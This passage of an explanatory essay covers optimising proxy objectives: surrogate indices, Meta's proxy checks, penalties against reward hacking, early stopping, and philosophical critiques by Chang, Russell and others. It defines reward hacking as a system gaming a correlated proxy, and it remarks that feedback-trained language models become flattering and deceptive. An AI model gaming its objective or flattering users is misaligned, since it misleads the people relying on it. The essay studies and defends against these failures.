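- The early outcomes must carry all the relevant information about the program. Once an analyst knows a user's early outcomes and characteristics, knowing which program the user had must not improve the prediction. This is the *surrogacy* condition.
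- The early outcomes must predict the later one in the same way in the older records and in the experiment.

A strong correlation between visits and subscriptions does not satisfy these conditions. People with more free time may both visit more often and keep their subscriptions longer, so persuading a busy person to visit for an extra day might add only 1 point instead of 5. The new program would then raise subscriptions by 0.4 points through extra visits. If it also recommends clickbait that gradually reduces users' trust in the site, and this lowers subscriptions by 1 point, the net effect is a fall of 0.6 points, although the index predicted a rise of 2. Statisticians call this reversal the *surrogate paradox*. Tracking more early outcomes, such as complaints, may capture the loss of trust. But hidden differences such as free time can still make the index overestimate the effect, as *Nonparametric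 Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains.

The method has sometimes worked well. In a field test in *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), after the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from estimates based on a company's actual revenue over 18 months. A policy optimised directly for revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice.

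*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought that effects rarely change direction over time, and that it is often hard to find a better predictor of the measure a company cares about than its own early value. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reports that at Netflix, decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched those based on two months in 95% of 200 experiments. It argues that the chance to run more tests outweighs the loss of reliability. But two months is still short compared with the years some harms take to develop. A 21-month experiment in which the music service Pandora varied the number of adverts showed that estimates from ordinary user records were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

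### The "proxymate" checks

Meta has released free software for deciding whether a proxy is good enough. It needs past cases with records of both the proxy and the slower or more expensive outcome it replaces. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) organises the checks into four levels.

| Level | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Representativity | Do the cases with both outcomes resemble the whole population? | Human reviewers mostly saw posts that software had already flagged |
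| Unit | Does the proxy match the outcome in individual cases? | Of the posts that a detector rates 80% likely to be scams, only half are |
| Estimate | Does the proxy lead to the same overall conclusion? | The proxy's errors are more common in one arm of an experiment |
| Domain | Does the relationship hold in other places, periods or experiments? | A detector that works in one country does badly in another |

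Analysts can fix some failures by giving more weight to the kinds of case that reviewers rarely saw, or by converting the detector's "80%" into 50%. If posts with higher scores are no more likely to be scams, analysts need a different detector.

The order of the checks matters, because a correction based on unrepresentative cases can leave the bias in place or increase it. Darmon and colleagues also prove that one common correction makes estimates less accurate if the proxy was already adequate.

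The paper describes six uses of the test at Meta. In four, the team adopted a proxy, in some cases after adjusting it. In the other two it rejected every candidate, and so avoided training a personalisation model on biased outcomes. The rejections are a good sign, since a test that approved every proxy would be useless. But most of the roughly 7,500 experiments a year that use the adopted proxies concern longer-term "conversions", such as purchases after an advert. There the software checks a fast commercial proxy against a slower one, so it cannot help a court that has no record of who really committed crimes to check against.

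### Extra terms, hard limits and several proxies

If a proxy omits something measurable, the designer can add it to the objective. The weight need not be exact. In Neth's example, where value is happiness plus beauty, maximising happiness alone lowered the value from 6 to 4.25, when 6.64 was possible. If the objective also counts beauty at half its true weight, the system settles at about 3.74 units of happiness and 2.74 of beauty, with a value of 6.47. At a tenth of the true weight, the value is 5.05, which is better than ignoring beauty but still below the starting value.

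The resource limit in this example helps by discouraging lopsided outcomes, because each further unit of a feature uses twice as much of the resource as the last. If every unit of a feature used the same amount, the system would put everything into the feature with the most weight per unit of resource. A slightly wrong weight could then switch it from one extreme to the other.

A hard constraint sets a limit that the system may not cross, whatever the gain. If the designer requires at least 3 units of beauty, maximising happiness gives a value of 6.58, but a minimum of 2 gives only 6. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that constraints shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the right limits. The objection is fair when the limit applies to something vague, such as wellbeing, but limits on actions can be easier to set. An agronomist who cannot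 say how much leaching is acceptable may still know that six tonnes of nitrogen per hectare is absurd. In the maize experiment, even loose limits on doses prevented the worst losses.

Using several proxies can help if their errors differ. In the earlier example of choosing the best of 100 teaching programmes, the winner on a single exam had an average true value of 1.8. If the district averaged four equally noisy exams with independent errors, the winner's true value would average about 2.2. If the errors were identical, for instance because all four exams rewarded the same test technique, the extra exams would add nothing. Neth warns that even a set of proxies can miss features that nobody can measure.

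### When to apply the user's priorities

Even a designer who knows exactly how to weigh errors can apply the weights at the wrong stage. Suppose a hospital considers a missed case of pneumonia 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Developers would commonly train its X-ray model with a loss that penalises errors on pneumonia cases 99 times as heavily as other errors. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) compared this with training on unweighted errors and applying the 99-to-1 weights to the model's predictions afterwards.

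The researchers judged both methods by the weighted loss, where lower is better. The first method, which used the weights in training, was trained on this same measure but still did worse. Over five runs, the average loss for pneumonia was 0.805 with weights in training and 0.749, about 7% lower, with weights applied afterwards. Applying the weights afterwards also did better, by 1.4% to 27.3%, for three other chest conditions and two tasks with everyday pictures.

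Autor and colleagues explain this by separating what a model learns from what it chooses to report. If an X-ray indicates a probability *q* of pneumonia, a model with 99-to-1 weights does best to report

99*q* / (99*q* + 1 − *q*)

The weighted model should report about 92% when the true probability is 10%, and 99% when it is 50%. These reports are so close that training does little to teach the model to tell such patients apart. An unweighted model should report 10% and 50%, so training does more to teach it the difference. The hospital can then apply its own rule of treating anyone with a probability above 1%. If its priorities change, it can change the rule without retraining the model.

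The benefit for final diagnoses was smaller. A score that counted correct diagnoses with the same weights improved by 5.8% for pneumonia but did not change for two of the other conditions. The weights were still necessary, since weighted training did better than an unweighted model with unadjusted predictions. The theory also allows weighted training to do better on some tasks, perhaps very easy ones.

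The study covers models that classify, not agents that act over time, and it assumes the labels are right. In the health-spending case, the remedy was to change the label, and no weighting of errors would have corrected the problem.

### A penalty for leaving familiar behaviour

Designers who cannot improve a proxy further can limit how far a system pursues it, for example by stopping training early. Laidlaw and colleagues propose another method, based on how people come to trust a proxy.

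Laidlaw and colleagues argue that a designer usually picks a proxy with some ordinary range of behaviour in mind, which they call the *base policy*. In one of their examples, a few self-driving cars try to improve traffic flow among human drivers. The true aim is to reduce everyone's total travel time, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter travel times, so average speed is a *correlated proxy*. But the correlation could disappear if a program found unusual ways to raise average speed, such as keeping other cars from joining a fast road. Laidlaw and colleagues define *reward hacking* as optimising a correlated proxy in a way that produces a worse true result than the base policy.

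Their remedy is to train the system on

proxy reward − λ × departure from the base policy

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They measure departure by comparing how often the system and the base policy take each action in each situation. For each combination, the analyst squares the difference between the two frequencies and divides by the base policy's frequency. The sum is the *chi-squared divergence*. If the base policy does something 20% of the time and the system does it 29% of the time, this adds about 0.04. If the frequency rises from 1% to 10%, the increase is the same size but adds 0.81. The penalty therefore falls most heavily on behaviour that was rare when the designer judged the proxy to be reliable.

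This leads to a guarantee. Let *r* be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and *D* the chi-squared divergence. If gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × *D*)) / *r*

Suppose *r* is 0.8 and the system gains 0.5 on the proxy. If *D* is 0.36, the true gain is at least 0.175. If the system had to depart much further for the same proxy gain, raising *D* to 1, the lower limit would be −0.125, so the true reward might have fallen.

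Developers of language models already use a related penalty, but it compares only the actions taken in each situation, ignoring how often each situation arises. If a car steers one degree further left at every moment, each action barely changes, but the car soon leaves the road. Laidlaw and colleagues tested their version, which accounts for how often situations arise, on simulated traffic, pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and on training a language model from human preferences. In all four, it led to better results on the true objective than the usual penalty.

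A designer needs to know the correlation to choose λ with confidence, and estimating it requires some measurements of the true reward. The result also depends on the base policy. Florida's usual farming practice wasted so much fertiliser that a heavy penalty for departing from it would have preserved much of the pollution. The penalty also discourages good discoveries, such as planting dwarf tomatoes much more densely than usual. The penalty suits cases where present practice is acceptable and a bad surprise would do serious harm.

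### Stopping before an unknown breaking point

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues for limits on more general grounds. Very large errors in a proxy can make further optimisation harmful, but working out how common they are requires a mathematical description of the goal, and anyone who had one would not need a proxy. It is therefore impossible to know in advance when the value will start to fall. The paper recommends stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or using a model too small to optimise beyond a certain point.

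They wrote about general-purpose AI, where they consider serious failure a plausible default because human preferences are so complex. The argument is weaker for some narrow systems, because researchers can measure leaching in a crop simulator, or check a health score against blood tests, to find roughly where a proxy starts to fail. Someone who doesn't know where that point is also can't tell how large the safety margin should be. Too large a margin gives up real benefits, as it did in the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues.

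### Changing the proxy as the world changes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who proved that a machine drives features omitted from its proxy to their lowest possible values, also looked for ways to prevent this. If the machine can leave every omitted feature unchanged, any improvement in a suitable proxy is an equal improvement in value. But the machine would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has specified.

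Their other solution is for a person to replace the proxy at regular intervals. This fails without more assumptions, because a machine might destroy much of a feature the proxy omits for a tiny gain on the proxy, and the only safe course would be to switch it off at once. They therefore assume that the machine wastes nothing and lowers an omitted feature only to use its resources for the proxy. The person should then put in the proxy the features with the highest *sensitivity*, which is the extra value from each extra unit of resources. Value rises at first, and the person changes the proxy before it can fall. The machine must change the world slowly enough for the person to keep up.

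If the machine can also hold the omitted features fixed, the process leads to the best possible outcome. At each stage, the proxy consists of the most and least sensitive features. In the content site example, the lowest of the four features is always the most sensitive, because each further unit of a feature uses more resources than the last. The table shows how this could work from one starting point if the machine finishes with each pair before the person chooses the next.

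| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Wellbeing | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 8.06 | 17.06 |
| Optimise revenue and wellbeing | 5.74 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 5.74 | 19.49 |
| Optimise engagement quality and revenue | 4.58 | 4.58 | 5.00 | 5.74 | 19.91 |

Further rounds bring all four features towards 5 and the value towards its maximum of 20.

Neth objects that this requires people to measure what they could not measure in the first place. To identify wellbeing as the feature to trade away, someone must know that it is at 8.06 and how much value another unit would add. People who knew this could put wellbeing in the objective from the start. The machine must also hold the other features constant, which is difficult if nobody can observe them.

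Neth suggests a less demanding rule, "chill optimization". Designers build the best proxy they can, let the system optimize it, and stop the system if value starts to fall. They then look for a better proxy and try again. They need to know only whether value is rising or falling. In the example that starts with 3 units each of happiness and beauty, the rule would stop the system close to the best possible value. But the rule does not guarantee any improvement, because value may start falling immediately.

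### Who would notice, and when

The stopping rule depends on someone noticing the fall in time. Facebook once removed some of its quality controls, including those against clickbait, for a randomly chosen group of users. According to Sigerson and colleagues, these users were more active than others by most measures after one month, but less active after two years. The company could see the reversal only because it kept the two groups separate for two years, whereas experiments on such platforms ordinarily last from three days to three months.

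A designer who reacts too quickly can also make the opposite mistake and abandon a change that works. When YouTube gave lower rankings to "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, viewing time fell and then recovered, as it did with its penalty for clickbait. Viewing time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group. A designer who applied the stopping rule to viewing time in the third week would have dropped the change.

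Both companies were watching activity on their sites, which is itself a proxy. Harm that does not reduce activity would not appear in such data. The people outside the company who are best placed to notice a harm often cannot tell what caused it.

| Proxy | Possible harm | Who might notice first | What they might not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop yield | Nitrate in drinking water | People who use the water, perhaps years later | Which farms it came from |
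| Test scores | Pupils forget what they practised | Their teachers the following year | Whether the earlier lessons or the summer break caused it |
| Re-arrest | A court detains someone who would not have offended | The detained person, at once | How to prove what would have happened |
| Profit | Pricing software raises rents | Tenants, at their next renewal | Whether the software or higher demand is responsible |

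Neth similarly points out that value may fall for reasons unrelated to the proxy, such as a natural disaster. The system may even be preventing a worse decline, in which case stopping it would do harm.

A comparison group that the system does not affect can separate these explanations, and Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment. But some harms also reach the comparison group. If pricing software raises rents across a city, tenants whose landlords do not use it may also pay more, and comparing the two groups will then underestimate the damage.

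## Whether values can be pursued through proxies at all

Testing, limiting and periodically replacing a proxy all assume that some measurable quantity can stand in for what people care about, at least for a while. Ruth Chang, a philosopher and professor of jurisprudence at Oxford, thinks this assumption is usually false. If she is right, better proxies would not solve the problem.

### Chang's argument against proxies

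Chang made the argument in a February 2025 talk, which Cheng summarises in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*. Chang distinguishes evaluative ends, such as hiring the best candidate, from non-evaluative facts, which someone can record without judging what is good. How closely a CV resembles the CVs of current staff is a non-evaluative fact. Designers assume they can reach an evaluative end by pursuing a non-evaluative proxy across a wide range of circumstances. Chang calls this assumption "values proxy" and says such proxies must eventually fail, however impressive the early results.

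Chang's reason is that what matters varies with the circumstances. In *Three Dogmas of Normativity*, she argues that one thing is better than another only with respect to some consideration, such as justice or skill at a job, and that the same fact can count in favour of an option under one consideration and against it under another. Ten years in one post may be a good sign for a hospital that wants someone to maintain its records but a bad sign for a new company that wants someone who will keep changing how it works, so a formula that adds points for long service will be wrong for one of them.

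A designer could reply by adding the type of job to the formula. That works if someone can list in advance which circumstances matter and how they change the points. Such a list may never be complete for hiring in general, but it might be good enough for one kind of job at one company. So proxies need not all fail just because what matters varies, but this variation is a strong reason to distrust a proxy taken from one setting and used in another.

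### Options that are "on a par"

Chang's second complaint is about how designers combine several aims. They usually give each aim a weight, then adjust the weights until the results seem acceptable. A weighted score implies that each option is better than, worse than or equal to another. Chang thinks there is a fourth possibility, that two options are *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable and similar in overall value, but neither is better and they are not equally good.

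The usual evidence for such cases is the *small-improvement test*, which the philosopher Kangyu Wang (2025) explains in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*. Suppose you are choosing between careers in law and philosophy:

1. Neither career seems better than the other.
2. Someone adds £500 a year to the law salary. Law with the extra £500 is better than law without it.
3. If the two careers had been equally good, law with the extra £500 would now be better than philosophy.
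4. But £500 does not settle the choice. The careers were therefore not equally good.

The test rules out equality but does not prove parity. You might not know enough about the careers, they might be impossible to compare, or "a better career" might be vague. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang separates parity from these cases by asking whether it would be acceptable to toss a coin. She thinks it would be in those cases, but never if the options were on a par. Wang disagrees, because tossing a coin seems a fine way to choose between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, even if neither is better and they are not equal. Some philosophers hold that every hard choice has a right answer that people don't know, though Wang describes this as a minority view.

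Designers can take the problem seriously without settling that debate. If a program gives each career a single score and the scores are equal, any improvement that raises one score, however small, will break the tie. The program therefore cannot represent a choice that stays just as hard when one career offers £500 more.

Chang believes that people resolve such choices by *commitment*. A person who commits to philosophy puts their "very self" behind it, and this creates a new reason to be a philosopher. People can also drift into an option without committing to it. A machine might predict which career someone will commit to, but in Chang's view the prediction does not create the reason.

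### Systems that ask for a commitment

According to Cheng, Chang wants designers to build "value-based" AI that mostly avoids non-evaluative proxies and works directly with evaluative facts. She thinks these systems would have to be small, with a separate one for each normative problem rather than each practical task. For instance, ranking applicants for a job and for a hardship grant would need separate systems because one is about merit and the other is about need, even though a programmer might see them as the same task.

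When options are on a par, the system would stop for a person's input. Oxford's Faculty of Law describes a one-year project to develop this idea in *The Parity Model*. In its recruitment example, the program applies evaluative criteria, flags a hard choice between candidates and prompts the hiring committee to say what matters most. The committee's answer settles that case and changes how the program handles later ones. The project uses simplified "toy" models, so it cannot yet show whether real committees would make better choices.

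In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang*, the student interviewer suggested that a program unable to recognise hard choices would still do well in all the easy ones. Chang replied with the example of parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. None of the choices need be bad, but the child would live the parents' idea of a life. This is a good reason not to let software settle the hard choices in one's own life, but a weaker one when a company chooses between two suppliers.

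### Value judgements are also measurements

A value-based system needs a source for its value judgements. If a committee rates each candidate's integrity from 1 to 10, the rating also depends on the committee's mood and prejudices, and on how well the candidate performs in interviews. Candidates can learn to sound honest, and a program trained to earn high ratings can learn something similar. Neth notes that language models trained on human feedback become flattering and deceptive because users like it.

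Chang could answer that a committee, unlike a program that compares CVs, is at least trying to judge integrity. A committee can also notice something relevant that nobody anticipated. These advantages make the committee's rating a better measure of integrity, but it is still a measure. An evaluative judgement is also not always the best replacement for a bad proxy. In the health-care case, Obermeyer and colleagues greatly improved the choice of patients by replacing one non-evaluative label, spending, with another, the number of active chronic conditions.

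Chang criticises proxies used across a wide range of circumstances, which leaves room for proxies with a narrow use. Neth calls a proxy "locally valid" if raising it also raises the true value in some neighbourhood of the starting point. Profit was such a proxy in the simulated Florida maize field, as long as nitrogen had a price. In practice, it is hard to recognise when circumstances have moved outside the range in which a proxy works.

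### A program that can recognise a hard choice

Wang agrees with Chang that current decision-making programs cannot identify hard choices, but criticises her for not saying which kind of AI she means. A chatbot, for example, can describe a choice as hard. Wang regards this as predicting what people would say, which is different from weighing the options.

A common alternative to weights is to list every option that no other option beats on all counts, but this does not identify hard choices either. Wang points out that preventing a genocide and eating a piece of cake could both be on the list, since only the second provides cake, but nobody would find the choice between them hard.

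Wang suggests giving the program several reasonable sets of weights and treating a choice as hard if they rank the options differently. Suppose a company rates Ana 8 for productivity and 4 for helping colleagues, and rates Ben 4 and 8. The last column shows Ana's score if her productivity rating rises to 8.5.

| Weight on productivity | Ben | Ana | Ana, slightly improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.6 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
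| 50% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.25 |
| 40% | 6.4 | 5.6 | 5.8 |

A program that used only the middle row would rate the candidates equal, then rank Ana higher after the small improvement. With all three rows, the results differ both before and after the improvement, so the program correctly treats the choice as hard. If Ana's rating for helping colleagues rose from 4 to 6, she would win under all three sets of weights and the choice would no longer be hard.

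Wang presents this as a conceptual proposal and has not tested it. Chang might reject it, because she doubts that even rough rates of exchange between values reflect how those values compare. The proposal also still depends on the ratings, and someone has to decide that 40% and 60% are reasonable weights but 20% is not. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) applies Chang's theory to the dilemmas people face when they design, train and deploy a system.

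Asking a person is also not always practical. A self-driving car cannot hand back control every time it must trade a small amount of safety for speed. Wang adds that people have long let ordinary computer programs make choices for them without expecting the programs to recognise which choices are hard. The case for stopping to ask is strongest for decisions that are slow, infrequent and important.

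### Russell's uncertain machine

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes that machines should not have a fixed objective. Gardels quotes him in *Human-Compatible AI* as saying that it is a mistake to "put in" values because getting them exactly right is so difficult. Russell thinks a machine should instead learn to predict which life each person would prefer, and should treat its predictions as uncertain and incomplete.

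Suppose a farm program could drain a pond and grow another $1,000 of maize. It estimates an 80% chance that the farmer does not care about the pond and a 20% chance that losing it would be as bad for the farmer as losing $10,000. A program that maximises profit would drain it. An uncertain program would calculate the expected value of each option:

- Draining the pond: 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × (1,000 − 10,000) = −$1,000
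- Leaving it alone: $0
- Asking the farmer, at a cost of $20 in time, and draining it only if the farmer does not mind: 0.8 × 1,000 − 20 = $780

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's machine would sacrifice any feature its proxy omitted, but this program asks first and protects the pond because it allows for the possibility that the pond matters. It could still destroy something whose possible importance it did not account for.

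*How to prevent AI from taking over the world* (Chang, 2021) argues that if our values do not fit on a numerical scale, even a designer who knew everything about them could not build them into a machine, so ignorance is not the main problem. For example, a farmer may have no price for a pond, and then there is no correct figure for a program to learn.

She also argues that people create some of their values by choosing, so watching their behaviour will not reveal those values. Wang makes the related point that a past choice does not show why someone made it. Someone who went to Lisbon instead of Barcelona may have preferred it, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it after thinking the choice over, and the booking is the same in all three cases.

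Her third objection, from the 2025 talk, is that preferences are not values. Russell uses the word "preferences" deliberately, to avoid suggesting that machines should settle moral questions. He adds that moral dilemmas have good arguments on both sides, so a machine could get most dilemmas wrong without causing a catastrophe. That may be reassuring about human survival, but not about harm to individuals, such as someone a court has wrongly jailed.

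Russell's machine could meet part of the second objection by asking people about their commitments and updating its predictions. But Russell and Chang would still disagree about what the machine should do when it can predict someone's choice with 99% confidence. Russell's reasoning implies that it should act without asking if the remaining risk is smaller than the burden of asking. Chang's view implies that the person still has to make the commitment if the options are on a par.

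Russell also answers the objection that values are too diverse for one machine. He argues that a machine that added up everyone's preferences would follow local preferences whenever its action affected only one community. If the action affected communities with conflicting preferences, someone would have to make a trade-off whether or not a machine was involved. This explains how a machine could respect different values, but not how it should compare one person's loss with another person's gain.

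### Neth's dilemma

Neth argues against proxies without relying on parity. He describes a dilemma for anyone who wants to make decisions by maximising a *utility function*, a formula that gives each state of the world a number for how good it is. A broad function that includes everything relevant might be right, but nobody can write it down. It is possible to write down a narrow function, such as income, but maximising it is likely to damage whatever it leaves out.

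Starting with preferences instead of a formula does not avoid the dilemma. Decision theorists have proved that if someone's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, that person acts as if maximising some utility function, even if nobody has written it down. One condition is that anyone who prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* must also prefer *a* to *c*. But a machine could meet every condition and still have terrible aims. Having it learn human preferences leaves the same dilemma, because under the usual assumptions, learning all of a person's preferences is equivalent to learning their utility function.

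Chang denies that values always have a correct rate of exchange, whereas Neth's basic model allows that they do and shows that a proxy can still fail. Even Actual Balance, his condition for a proxy to leave things worse than they were at the start, does not require every pair of states to be ranked. A critic of proxies can therefore accept Neth's argument without accepting Chang's theory of value.

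Neth thinks the dilemma affects cost-benefit analysis and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, because both rely on metrics that are best understood as proxies. His results concern the long run, so they do not rule out using such metrics for a time.

### When people adopt the metric

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term *value capture* for cases in which people adopt a simplified metric as their own value. For example, someone might start counting steps to get healthier and end up caring about the count itself, walking on an injured ankle to reach 10,000. Gaming a metric is different because it doesn't require this change in values. A teacher who changes pupils' answers to earn a bonus may know that the pupils have learned nothing.

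Neth agrees with Nguyen that metrics distort values, but he does not think this makes metrics bad overall, since they also help people make decisions that would otherwise be too complicated. He suggests that value capture is often bad because pursuing the metric eventually reduces what the person originally cared about. Here he judges the outcome by the original value, but a walker who now cares only about steps might see no loss.

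Value capture would weaken several proposed remedies. Neth's rule of stopping when things get worse works only if someone can still tell that they are. A machine like Russell's might observe a university department that has come to care only about citations and infer that citations are what the department wants. Chang's approach requires a way to tell whether the department has committed to citations or merely drifted into counting them. Asking its members may not help, because they might sincerely say that citations matter most.

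### Who chooses the objective

In *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, the economist Maximilian Kasy (2026) argues that most controversies about AI arise because people disagree about the objective, not because a system failed to achieve it, and that discussions of faulty proxies often miss this. For example, an employer that uses software to reject applicants likely to join a union may be getting exactly what it wants. Kasy says that whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy chooses the objective, and that the people affected by the decisions should have a say.

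This fits the landlords who used pricing software better than it fits the health-spending algorithm. Higher rents benefit landlords at their tenants' expense, so a more accurate measure of profit would not resolve the conflict. But the hospitals' programme was meant to help the sickest patients and prevent avoidable costs, and a better label served both aims, so people could see that the old label was worse without first settling a political dispute. Even when people share control of a system, they still have to choose a measurable objective for it, and they may choose a bad one.

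Travis LaCroix (2026) treats both kinds of problem together in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. He asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost. He borrows from economists' work on *principals*, people who delegate a task, and *agents*, who carry it out. A system can go wrong in three ways:

- Its objective may not match what the principal wants.
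- People may be unable to see or check what it is doing.
- It may serve one group at another's expense. LaCroix counts the people whom a system affects as possible principals, along with its owners and users.

Fixing one of these problems does not fix the others, and they can make each other worse. In predictive policing, for example, arrest data are a poor stand-in for crime, and the communities most affected are the least able to get the model corrected. LaCroix concludes that alignment needs continuing institutions through which people can set objectives, evaluate systems and contest decisions. His framework is better for finding where a problem lies than for deciding how much one group should give up for another.

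### What each view would mean for a sentencing score

Suppose a state gives judges a tool that scores offenders' risk of re-arrest within three years and recommends prison for those above a cut-off. A 19-year-old convicted of burglary scores just above it. His youth raises his predicted risk but is also a reason to blame him less. None of these writers has designed a sentencing tool, so readers have to infer their recommendations from their arguments.

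Chang, who gives fair sentencing as an example of an evaluative decision, would object to treating a prediction of re-arrest as a guide to the right sentence. She might want one system to assess how much punishment the burglary deserves and another to assess how dangerous the defendant is. If prison and probation were on a par, the system would report this and the judge would commit to one. But Chang describes commitment mainly as a way for people to create reasons for themselves, and the judge's commitment would decide someone else's punishment. Two judges could also commit to different sentences in similar cases, which would undermine consistency. A court could reduce this inconsistency by making one public commitment for all such cases, much like a sentencing guideline.

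Russell's approach would make the system uncertain about what people want from a sentence, instead of giving it the fixed aim of preventing re-arrest. The system could ask the judge when it was unsure, but it would also need a rule for whose preferences count. Suppose 10,000 residents would each gain 1 unit of satisfaction from a long sentence and the defendant would lose 5,000 units. Adding up preferences favours the long sentence, even if it is far more than he deserves. Russell accepts limits on how much some preferences should count, such as those based on a religious belief that requires killing someone. A court would have to decide whether a wish for harsh punishment should have a similar limit.

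Under Neth's argument, the court could keep using the score if it did not rely on it too heavily. The state could let the score influence only a small part of the sentence, and stop using it if sentencing got worse. The state could not judge this from re-arrest figures alone, because those could improve while sentences became less just.

Nguyen would worry that judges, after years of using the score, might come to think that a good sentence is simply one that prevents re-arrest. The state could ask them to write a provisional sentence and their reasons before they see the score. This might help them keep the other aims of sentencing in mind, though they could still change the sentence to match the recommendation.

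Kasy would ask who chose re-arrest as the objective, and would give defendants, victims and heavily policed neighbourhoods a say in it. If they all took part and a majority voted to keep it, that would answer much of Kasy's complaint but not Chang's, because a vote does not turn a prediction of re-arrest into a judgement about what someone deserves. LaCroix would still ask how the decision harms the people who lost the vote, and whether a 19-year-old just above the cut-off has any way to challenge his score.
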